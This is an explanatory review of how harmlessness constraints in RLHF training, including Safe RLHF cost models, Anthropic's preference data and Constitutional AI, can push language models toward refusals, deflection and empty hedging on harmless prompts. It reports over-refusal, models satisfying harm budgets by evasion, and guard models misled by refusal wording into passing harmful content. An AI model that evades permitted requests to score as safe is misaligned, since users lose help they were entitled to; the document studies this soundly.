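# Refusal and evasion as a cheap way to meet harmlessness constraints in language model training

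## How a harmlessness budget works, and what counts as evasion

A harmlessness budget is an upper limit on the average harmfulness of a language model's responses, as measured by a learned scoring function. Researchers apply this limit during training while rewarding the model for being helpful. The aim is a model that gives as much help as it safely can. But refusals and vague or empty answers rarely contain anything harmful, so a model can stay within its budget by avoiding requests that it could have answered safely and well.

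A user might ask which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. This is a borderline prompt, meaning a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic. A model could respond with quantities and instructions for filling a room with the gas. It could instead tell the user to keep bleach away from ammonia and acidic cleaners, and to get into fresh air if a mixture starts to fume. Or it could reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Only the first response counts against a harm budget. The safety advice and the refusal are both harmless, so the budget doesn't favor the advice, even though only the advice helps the user.

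### Training on preferences

The harmlessness budget is added to a standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model, a learned function that scores how helpful a response is. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

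The preferences usually come in pairs. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the case of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. An annotator picks the polite draft, and the pair goes into the dataset. The reward model r then has to make such choices probable under a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

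P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. Zeng and colleagues note that the data determine a unique reward function only if the score of some reference response is already known. Comparisons therefore show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is acceptable, which we need to know to apply a budget.

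In the reinforcement learning step the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so that pushing too hard on it produces responses that score well and serve users badly. The usual safeguard is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model. Training subtracts a penalty, with weight β, that grows as the new model's probabilities depart from those of the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). The ideal solution has a simple form:

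new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 1, scoring 2 points above an alternative multiplies a response's odds against it by about 7.4. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55. The reference model's tendencies persist in both cases, and a response to which it gives zero probability stays at zero however high the reward.

### The Safe RLHF problem

To give a single preference label, annotators must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the judgement in two, and its formulation has become a common starting point for constrained training of this kind. Annotators rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also mark each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness data train a cost model C, which scores how harmful a response is.

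The paper illustrates the split with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other starts to explain. The explanation is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, so the two datasets record opposite preferences for the same pair.

In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary preference models capture the threshold between safe and unsafe poorly. Their cost model therefore uses safe and unsafe labels to fix a zero point, with harmful responses scoring above zero and harmless ones below. This zero point makes it meaningful to set a limit on the score.

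The limit that Dai and colleagues wanted was strict. It required C ≤ 0 for every response the model might give to every prompt. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why researchers retreat from this version: neural networks can hardly guarantee the cost of every possible response. The working version replaces the guarantee with an average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

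Here E denotes the average over training prompts and the model's own responses, and b is the cost budget, which Dai and colleagues write as −d and set at or below zero. Limiting the average cost is convenient, but it is a weaker constraint than limiting the cost of every response. With a budget of zero, a response with a cost of +3 is allowed if three others each have a cost of −1.

To solve the constrained problem, the method turns it into a contest over a single expression, the Lagrangian:

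min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −E[R] + λ · (E[C] − b)

The symbol θ stands for the language model's parameters and λ for the multiplier, the weight on cost. Training alternates between the two. With λ held still, the optimiser changes the model so as to raise R − λC, less the penalty for leaving the reference model. Then the multiplier moves, using a running average of recent costs:

ln λ(next) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − b)

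where α sets the step size. If average cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so harm weighs more in the next round of updates. If the model is within budget, λ falls and helpfulness regains influence. Dai and colleagues chose a moving weight because a fixed one risks over-emphasising either aim. The rule acts on the logarithm of λ, so λ can shrink towards zero without reaching it, and a lower cost continues to earn the model a little even after it has met the budget.

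Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe the multiplier λ as a shadow price for harmfulness, meaning the rate at which reward trades against harm. They prove that raising λ never raises the optimal policy's average harm score, and that if the best λ is above zero, this average equals the budget. Both results concern an exact optimum over all possible policies (rules that assign probabilities to responses), so they need not hold for a neural network partway through training.

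Invented scores for the three responses about cleaning products show the arithmetic, with a budget of zero.

| Response | Reward R | Cost C | R − λC at λ = 0 | R − λC at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for the gas | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Safety advice | 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| Refusal | −2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

Without a penalty for harm, the recipe scores highest. At λ = 1 the safety advice scores highest, which is the result the method is meant to produce. The advice's lead over the refusal narrows from 6 points to 4 because the refusal has a lower harm score in this example. If the two harm scores were equal, no value of λ could change which of these two responses ranks higher.

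### Forms of evasion

Evasion covers any response that avoids the substance of a request. Its plainest form is the open refusal, like the "I can't help with that" above, with or without a reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify a refusal as explicit when its wording directly negates the requested action and implicit when the reader has to infer the refusal.

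Deflection is one implicit form of refusal. A model asked about dangerous mixtures might reply, "I'd be happy to suggest a cleaning routine for your kitchen instead." Li and colleagues distinguish such an offer from an "executed alternative", in which the response provides substantive help of another kind. This distinction is worth keeping because an executed alternative may be the right response to a dangerous request. Coarser schemes don't make it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) follows OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, in counting a response as an "indirect refusal" whenever it offers alternatives without answering the original question.

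Hedging without content is harder to spot: "Some household products can be risky in combination, and the effects depend on many factors, so it is wise to be careful." This is true, but it doesn't tell the user which products to keep apart. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar behavior called "partial compliance", in which a response looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and contains no refusal phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses "pseudo-compliance" for partial refusals and overly cautious responses, and its automatic judge separates these from genuine compliance.

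An empty or generic answer is even more evasive and would fit almost any prompt: "Safety is important. Always read the label and consult a professional." In the most extreme case, the model returns no text at all. In Li and colleagues' survey of 16 models, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error in 2% of cases.

Vague answers are sometimes appropriate. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 participants to rate responses to requests with benign and malicious motives, and found that partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. They recommend it for turning down risky requests. The same text can be a sensible reply to someone seeking a weapon but is an evasion when the user only wants to clean a bathroom safely.

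Open refusals are also easier to count than less explicit forms of evasion. When Li and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human coders on 77 non-compliant responses, the two agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether the refusal was explicit, but in only 83.1% on whether the response supplied a substantive alternative. The five-point severity scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a similar problem. Its second step, "soft/partial refusal", covers both answers that omit key details and answers that decline the exact request but offer a useful safe alternative, so a model could shift from offering alternatives to omitting details without changing its score.

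Evasion matters in practice even when a model doesn't explicitly refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared safety-trained models with versions whose refusal mechanism had been removed, using harmless prompts in six languages and a judge model that picked the more helpful response in each pair. On the hardest prompts, differences in refusal rates between English and the other languages closely tracked the differences in lost helpfulness. On two easier benchmarks, the refusal gap was close to zero in most settings, but a gap in helpfulness remained. When both versions complied, the most common reason for preferring one response was that it was more informative. These results give good reason to distrust any evaluation that counts only explicit refusals, but the study did not isolate the effect of constrained training, so it doesn't show how much of the loss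 a harm budget would cause.

### Justified refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is justified when doing what the user asks would be harmful, as it clearly would be with the serial-killer request. Over-refusal means declining or evading a request that the model could have answered safely.

Published definitions of over-refusal are mostly narrower. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) limits the term to refusing a query that sounds harmful but is benign. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) ties it to harmless prompts that share surface features with toxic ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about a computer program. By contrast, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts refusal of a benign task as over-refusal even if the text the user supplies is harmful. Under that definition, a model that refuses to translate a threatening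 letter for the person who received it is over-refusing.

The broader definition is more useful here because it includes evasions that contain no refusal phrase and depends on whether a safe answer was available. The user's motive is a much less workable test. Zheng and colleagues built 45 queries that each fit both an innocent purpose and a malicious one. A request for classic jokes might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for ways to insult people. A model that sees only the query cannot distinguish the two users, but it can still consider what a safe answer would contain.

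### What the budget leaves to the objective

The cost budget allows any policy whose average cost is at most b. This can include a model that gives safe, helpful answers, but also one that refuses every prompt, provided the cost model scores refusals at or below b. Chittepu and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that at least one policy has an average cost strictly below b, and refusing every prompt would often satisfy that assumption. The constraint doesn't include helpfulness, which is protected only by the objective, E[R], and the reference model's existing tendencies.

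Constrained training need not end in evasion. The optimum would favour safe, helpful answers if the reward model scored them well above refusals, the cost model scored the two alike, and the reference model produced such answers often enough for the optimiser to find them. Replacing refusals with help would then raise reward without raising the cost score. Whether these conditions hold depends on the labels, the learned models and the optimiser, so it cannot be determined from the form of the problem alone.

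Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that "a model refusing to answer can be considered safe" and yet be unhelpful, and they aim for a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". Their formulation includes a constraint for safety but none for willingness to respond, which depends instead on the reward model scoring safe, helpful answers far enough above refusals.

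## How harmlessness labels come to favour evasion

Harmlessness labels partly determine whether constrained training produces safe help or refusal. Annotators create these labels by comparing responses according to instructions. If an empty reply satisfies those instructions as well as a thoughtful one, the labels will reward empty replies.

### Choosing the worse response

In an early case, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response.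 The researchers wanted to explore fully how badly the models could behave, and they mostly let workers decide what "harmful" meant.

In red-teaming conversations, where workers tried to provoke harm, they picked the worse of two responses. This also identified the better one, but the chosen response became part of the conversation, and the next pair continued from it. These conversations therefore got worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations improved. The data mostly showed what to avoid, and Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

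The timing of the data collection probably made this worse. The first batch, from a model not yet trained on human preferences, contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches, from better models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. About 95% of the harmlessness data therefore compared responses from the project's earliest model.

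Many of the models trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

Their evidence came from comparing scores given by a single preference model (a reward model trained here on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences). They first scored the responses that workers had compared, keeping the helpfulness and red-teaming data separate. They then scored new responses from a 52-billion-parameter model at intervals during reinforcement learning. The harmlessness scores of these new responses reached the upper tail of the red-teaming data, where there were few human judgements to guide further improvement. The helpfulness scores stayed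 well within the range of the helpfulness data, so the model probably still had room to improve there.

Bai and colleagues thought the imbalance arose because harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can learn to recognise harmful requests and reply with something like "I can't answer that", which is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because if refusal counts as the least harmful behaviour, a model that already refuses has little left to improve. They wanted a model, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it.

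This diagnosis is plausible, but Bai and colleagues didn't test it by collecting the same data under a different instruction. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the mix of prompts mattered as well as the labels. They also planned to have workers choose the best possible response in future. Reversing the question had already led to errors in early versions of the experiment, because some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response.

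Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, also noticed that models they trained on Anthropic's preference data often abstained or gave too little detail. However, they attributed the poor performance to the data's long conversations, in which many utterances had little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Rewarding explanations over evasions

Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper traced this behaviour more directly to the labels, reporting that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

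It is less clear which instruction led workers to favour evasive responses. The main text of *Constitutional AI* says that workers chose the more harmless response, and that this likely produced data favouring evasion. A footnote adds that asking for the more harmful response, the instruction described in the earlier paper, may also have been a cause. Neither instruction asks workers to prefer a refusal with reasons over one that ends the discussion.

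The researchers now wanted a model that would still decline unethical requests but would always engage with the user and explain its objections. To train it, they replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It usually complied. They then told it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite the answer in light of that criticism. In one example, the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, while the rewritten one explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble. The researchers generated four successive rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a fresh model on them, along with helpful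 answers to ordinary requests.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a separate model picked the less harmful response in each pair. One of the principles asked which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This wording makes manners part of the judgement of harm, so a curt refusal is no longer the obvious choice. The researchers combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on both and used it for reinforcement learning.

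Crowdworkers then conversed with the resulting models and made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with the principles were less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues described them as "virtually never evasive" and published sample responses to support this.

For these ratings, the researchers had also changed the instructions, telling raters to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one when the two were equally harmless. The older kind of model had learned from labels that rewarded evasion but was now judged by raters who penalised it. This makes the comparison less useful as a test of the training method, but it shows how much a harmlessness score can depend on the instructions raters are given.

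As training on the human labels continued, the older kind of model did worse in the harmlessness comparisons, but its estimated harmfulness fell on a separate scale from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues made these estimates with a model trained on workers' ratings of whole conversations. They suspected that the older model was becoming more evasive, which would explain both results. They also thought the new instruction was why the harmlessness gap between this model and one trained only for helpfulness was smaller than in their earlier paper. But they had also changed their source of raters and improved their base models since that paper, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

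The new method penalised one kind of empty reply but could still produce another. When Bai and colleagues trained models for too long, some became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers judged this informally.

### Fourteen ways to be unsafe

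Safe RLHF kept human labels for harmlessness but separated the judgements more carefully. Dai and colleagues followed the two-stage procedure that Ji and colleagues developed for BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. They also based their annotation guides on those used for BeaverTails.

In the first stage, an annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm, and "controversial topics and politics". The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.

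Ji and colleagues adopted this checklist after a simpler procedure failed. For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked responses in a single pass. They disagreed with the researchers about what a harmless response to a harmful question should look like, including how much correctness mattered and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. This made much of the ranking data unusable. Splitting the safety judgement into 14 smaller ones raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

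The checklist doesn't always favour evasion. Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a good answer can neutralise a harmful question. Ji and colleagues wanted assistants to guide users rather than abstain. If a user expresses a prejudice, annotators must mark the answer unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice, so a model that only changed the subject could fail.

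Other rules make evasion the easier course:

- On politics and other subjective questions, a safe answer stays neutral and presents both sides, while a strong opinion is unsafe. The guide exempts some settled moral questions, such as whether Hitler was a bad person.
- On privacy, the model must refuse to give personal details even to someone who claims to be a relative, because it cannot know who the user's relatives are.
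- On health and safety, a wrong answer is unsafe. In a note on an answer that wrongly approves of eating 4,000 mg of salt, the guide advises, "Either don't say it, or don't say it wrong."

Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they make a substantive answer riskier than a refusal. Suppose a detailed answer has a 1% chance of failing each of the 14 checks, independently of the others. Its chance of failing at least one is then 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, and some of the real categories overlap, which would lower the total. Even so, a short refusal contains much less that could fail. In the earlier example about cleaning products, one dangerous factual error would make the safety advice unsafe, and "I can't help with that" avoids this risk because it makes no claims about the products.

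### Why separate rankings are cleaner

The second stage ranks responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In Dai and colleagues' serial-killer example, the refusal, which also warns the user about the legal risks, ranks higher for harmlessness, and the compliant response ranks higher for helpfulness.

Two annotators who agree that the response that complies is more useful and more dangerous could still disagree on a single overall ranking, because they weigh usefulness and danger differently. Ranking the responses separately on each quality removes this source of disagreement.

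Dai and colleagues tested the effect by asking annotators for a single overall preference between responses from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.53% when they judged safety separately. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of those they checked from separate rankings, but less than 80% of those from single rankings.

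The improvement is modest, since two people choosing between two responses at random would agree half the time. Separate rankings don't guarantee high agreement. The larger BeaverTails dataset also used them, and agreement was only 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. Agreement on whether an answer was safe was much higher, at 81.68%, so annotators clearly found this easier to judge than which of two answers was safer. Differences between the datasets make direct comparison with Dai and colleagues' figures unreliable.

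Separating the rankings has a drawback that these agreement rates don't capture. An annotator giving a single ranking can mark down one of two harmless responses for being useless, but with separate rankings that objection belongs in the helpfulness data. The harmlessness data, which are used to train the cost model, then contain much less information about whether a response helped the person who asked.

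### Refusals and irrelevant answers in the BeaverTails guide

The BeaverTails guide does give some credit for usefulness in the harmlessness ranking. It compares a direct refusal to a "non-stick pan" and accepts it as safe, but tells annotators that an answer with more advice, objective facts, legal grounds or moral guidance is safer. It also says that the safest answer is often the one that best removes the risk in the original question.

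Ji and colleagues and *Constitutional AI* both report a model's reply when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Ji and colleagues' model, trained with Safe RLHF, replied that the user couldn't, because stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. The rewritten answer in *Constitutional AI* also condemned theft, but suggested food banks and assistance programmes for anyone struggling to afford groceries. Both replies would count as safe under the guide, and the second should rank higher because it offers more guidance.

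This rule works against bare refusals of harmful requests, so the BeaverTails labels don't simply reward refusal. But the rule rewards help as a way of reducing risk. When a harmless question merely sounds dangerous, there is little risk to reduce, so annotators have less reason to rank a full answer above a refusal. Under the guide's other criteria for close cases, annotators should prefer less ambiguous wording, which counts against a vague hedge. But they should also prefer a more neutral stance and less legal risk, which a noncommittal answer can easily offer.

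The guide's harmlessness instructions are even more lenient towards irrelevant answers. When ranking helpfulness, annotators should place a mediocre answer to the actual question above an excellent answer to a different one, but the harmlessness instructions contain no matching penalty. In one of the guide's examples, a user asks what happened on January 6th and receives a false account of a presidential election in Ukraine. Annotators should label this answer safe because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality.

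The guide also requires every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. A safe but irrelevant answer therefore ranks above a detailed, mostly sound answer that fails a single category. This is defensible when the failure could hurt someone, but less so when a useful answer fails because it expresses a strong opinion.

The choice of questions limits what annotators can correct. Ji and colleagues drew theirs from collections of red-teaming prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful responses, and 55% of the labelled answers in the larger dataset were unsafe. Declining is the right response to many such questions. Dai and colleagues added prompts unrelated to safety, but these don't necessarily trigger refusals. A cost model would need comparisons between needless refusals and good answers on borderline prompts to learn that the refusals are no safer, and questions chosen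 to provoke harm are a poor source of such comparisons.

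## What a learned cost model cannot see

Harmlessness labels contain so little information about usefulness that even a cost model that reproduced them perfectly could give a good answer and an empty one the same score. Real cost models also make mistakes, some of which favour refusals.

### The terms of the loss

Dai and colleagues built their cost model from a language model with 7 billion parameters, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They trained it on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If annotators judged response A more harmful than response B, the loss for that pair is:

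−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s(A) · C(A)) − log σ(s(B) · C(B))

Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

The first term is a ranking loss with the same form as the reward model's loss, but with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". It depends only on the gap between the two scores, and is about 0.69 when they are equal, 0.13 when A scores 2 points higher and 0.02 when A scores 4 points higher.

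The other two terms place each response's score above or below zero. Dai and colleagues derive them by imagining a response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a score of zero. Labeling a real response harmful then counts as judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, and labeling it harmless counts as judging it less harmful.

In the earlier example about cleaning products, the safety advice and the refusal would both be labelled harmless. The terms for these labels treat both responses the same way, pushing their scores below zero, so only the ranking term can separate them. If annotators split evenly over which response was less harmful, the ranking term is lowest when the scores are equal. If four out of five chose the refusal, it is lowest when the refusal scores about 1.4 points below the advice. Making the advice more useful would not change the gap in either case unless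 it also changed the annotators' judgement of harm.

The ranking term can also push refusals' scores far below zero. Suppose annotators always judge the refusal less harmful than the advice. Every term that involves the refusal then pushes its score down. The harmless label on the advice pushes the advice's score down, while the ranking term pushes it up to widen the gap. For any given refusal score below zero, these two effects balance when the advice's score is exactly half the refusal's. If the refusal scores −4, the advice scores −2, and if the refusal scores −10, the advice scores −5.

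In the first round of training, nothing else in the loss stopped this slide. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on squared scores, with a weight of 0.01. With that penalty, the loss for a single pair taken alone would be lowest when the refusal scored about −5.4 and the advice about −2.5. Both scores are on the safe side of zero, but the cost budget in those rounds was −3, so a model that always gave the advice would exceed it.

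A real network scores many prompts at once, so it won't settle at these exact values. Which response scores lower also depends on the labels. For harmful questions, the BeaverTails guide tells annotators to rank a response with useful guidance above a bare refusal, and the same arithmetic would push the guidance's score further below zero than the refusal's. Refusals gain an advantage only on prompts where annotators favour them or the network generalises from their labels in the refusals' favour.

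### What the accuracy figures cover

On test data from the first round, Dai and colleagues' cost model ranked 74.47% of response pairs correctly and classified 95.62% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe by the sign of their cost. Ranking accuracy stayed similar, at 76.07% in the second round and 74.17% in the third. Safety classification accuracy fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third, so the later cost models misclassified about one response in seven.

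Each round had its own test data, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the cost model got worse. From the second round on, researchers added prompts they had written to attack the latest model. The responses also came from models that had already had safety training, so they probably included fewer obvious cases.

For over-refusal, the important comparisons are between two safe responses, but the ranking accuracy also counts easier pairs in which only one response is safe. Suppose half the pairs were easier ones and the first cost model ordered 95% of them correctly. It would then need to order only about 54% of the remaining pairs correctly, little better than guessing, to reach its overall score of 74.47%. These proportions are invented, but they show that a cost model can have respectable overall accuracy and almost no ability to rank safe responses.

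The classification figure has a similar gap because it combines safe answers scored as harmful with harmful answers scored as safe. Only the first kind of error penalises a model for helping.

### Training on harmlessness alone

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained reward models on the preference data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, using only the harmlessness comparisons, only the helpfulness comparisons, or both. They used three sizes each of two small language model families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and three random seeds for each setup, which gave 54 reward models. A higher score means a better response, so a model trained only on harmlessness works like a cost model with the sign reversed.

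They tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless prompts containing alarming words with prompts that a model should refuse. For each prompt, the reward model should score the appropriate response above the inappropriate one. They also used the safety portion of RM-Bench, but that portion takes its prompts from XSTest, so it isn't fully independent evidence. The table gives the average accuracy across the six architectures.

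| Training data | XSTest, refusal correct | XSTest, answer correct | RM-Bench, refusal correct | RM-Bench, answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 97.39% | 11.56% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 8.31% | 91.72% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 83.96% | 57.84% |

The models trained only on harmlessness nearly always preferred the refusal, whether or not the prompt called for one. Their 5.76% accuracy on the XSTest pairs is far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. An ideal measure of harm would rate a refusal and a safe answer to a harmless prompt about equally. The models had therefore learned something beyond harm, probably because their training data contained many refusals of harmful requests and few needless refusals of harmless ones.

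Tanwar and Atanasova also switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data. In the models trained only on harmlessness, accuracy rose by 27 points on XSTest prompts that should be answered and fell by 27 points on those that should be refused. The similar size of the two changes suggests that these neurons made the models more likely to refuse in general and did little to help them distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

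Adding helpfulness data helped, but the combined models still preferred the refusal in more than a third of the XSTest pairs where answering was correct. Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the problem to neurons shared by both objectives. The most active neurons in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random within each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

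They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the combined one. They scored whether the two sources changed accuracy in the same direction, from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.5 and random neurons scored 0.375. On helpfulness tasks, both scored close to zero, so the evidence of conflict comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

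This conflict is a reason to train separate reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does. But the cost model is then trained only on harmlessness, and models trained that way nearly always preferred refusals in these tests. The preference for answering then has to come entirely from the reward model, and it must be large enough to outweigh the difference in cost.

However, Tanwar and Atanasova trained their models with the ranking term alone, whereas Safe RLHF cost models also learn from safety labels. Their models' scores therefore have no meaningful zero, and the accuracy figures don't show how far apart the two responses scored. Safety labels might have moved more of the good answers into the safe range, but they would still give a good answer no advantage over a refusal.

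Another limit is that the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Dai and colleagues' cost model. Among the models trained only on harmlessness, accuracy on XSTest prompts that deserved an answer fell as size increased, from 6.67% to 3.20% in the GPT-2 family and from 8.27% to 4.40% in the SmolLM2 family. Increasing model size therefore didn't correct the bias in this range, but the trend may not continue in the much larger reward models that developers can now train.

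### Three errors that favour evasion

The cost model measures harm, so it gives a useful answer and an empty one the same score when both are harmless, and more accurate harm labels would not change that. This is the most basic error, though it counts as an error only if developers expect the cost model to protect helpfulness.

A false alarm is a mistake about harm itself, in which the cost model scores a safe answer as harmful because it discusses a risky topic. Safety advice about cleaning products has to mention toxic gas and name the chemicals that produce it, while an empty reply can avoid both. False alarms therefore tend to affect substantive answers. Training the cost model on more examples of safe answers about dangerous subjects should reduce them.

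The remaining error is to treat refusal wording as proof of safety. A response can include a refusal and still contain harmful material. A cost model that relies on the wording will score such a response too low, so some harmful responses pass as safe. Refusal phrases also lower the score by themselves, which gives refusals an advantage over direct answers that are equally safe.

The best evidence for this last error comes from guard models, which are classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two widely used datasets for training them. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts were refusals, and none of those refusals were labeled harmful. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating refusal wording as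 a sign of safety, without checking what else the response contains.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families and found that refusal wording could change a verdict on the same harmful content from harmful to harmless. Unrelated sentences generally had much less effect on the guards trained on the two audited datasets, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Smaller guards were usually more susceptible than larger ones from the same family.

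Two guards trained on Aegis2, a more varied dataset, or on data derived from it, were much less affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, some of which explain the potential harm, offer other help or move the conversation to a safer topic. This fits the idea that a classifier relies less on refusal wording when its training data includes many other kinds of safe response. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the added responses caused the improvement.

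Feng and colleagues also reduced the error without retraining by suppressing a small set of the guards' internal components, and the guards kept most of their ability to recognise genuine refusals. Recognising a refusal and treating it as evidence of safety therefore seem to be partly separate processes, so a developer might be able to correct the error while keeping the guard's ability to recognise refusals.

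Safe RLHF's first-round model produced the kind of response that would expose this error in a cost model. Its answer to a question about the ideal murder weapon contained two refusals, with a discussion between them of which weapons might suit the purpose. Dai and colleagues call this "partial harmfulness" and describe it as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless. They don't give the response's cost score, so the example shows that refusal and harm can occur together but not that their cost model missed the harm.

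### Replacing comparisons with absolute labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, attribute false alarms partly to the use of comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they have to rank one as more harmful, and the ranking term pushes its score up. They argue that this can move a safe response's score above zero, and that the problem gets worse with more responses per prompt. K responses allow K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but, by their count, only K safety labels, so five responses would give ten comparisons and five labels.

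They illustrate this with a very safe response that scores −0.9 and another safe response that annotators always judge more harmful than the first. With twice as many comparisons as labels, the loss is lowest when the second response scores about +0.1, which classifies it as unsafe despite its safe label.

This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so ten comparisons have twenty label terms, and the ratio stays at two per comparison for any number of responses. With this count, the second response in the example would settle at −0.45, half the score of the safer one. The argument would apply only to a version of the method that counted each label once.

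Pandit and colleagues' second example has a different problem. It puts the safe response where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one, so the loss appears to penalize a correct ranking. Putting the two responses in the correct positions lowers the loss from the reported 12.2 to about 0.4.

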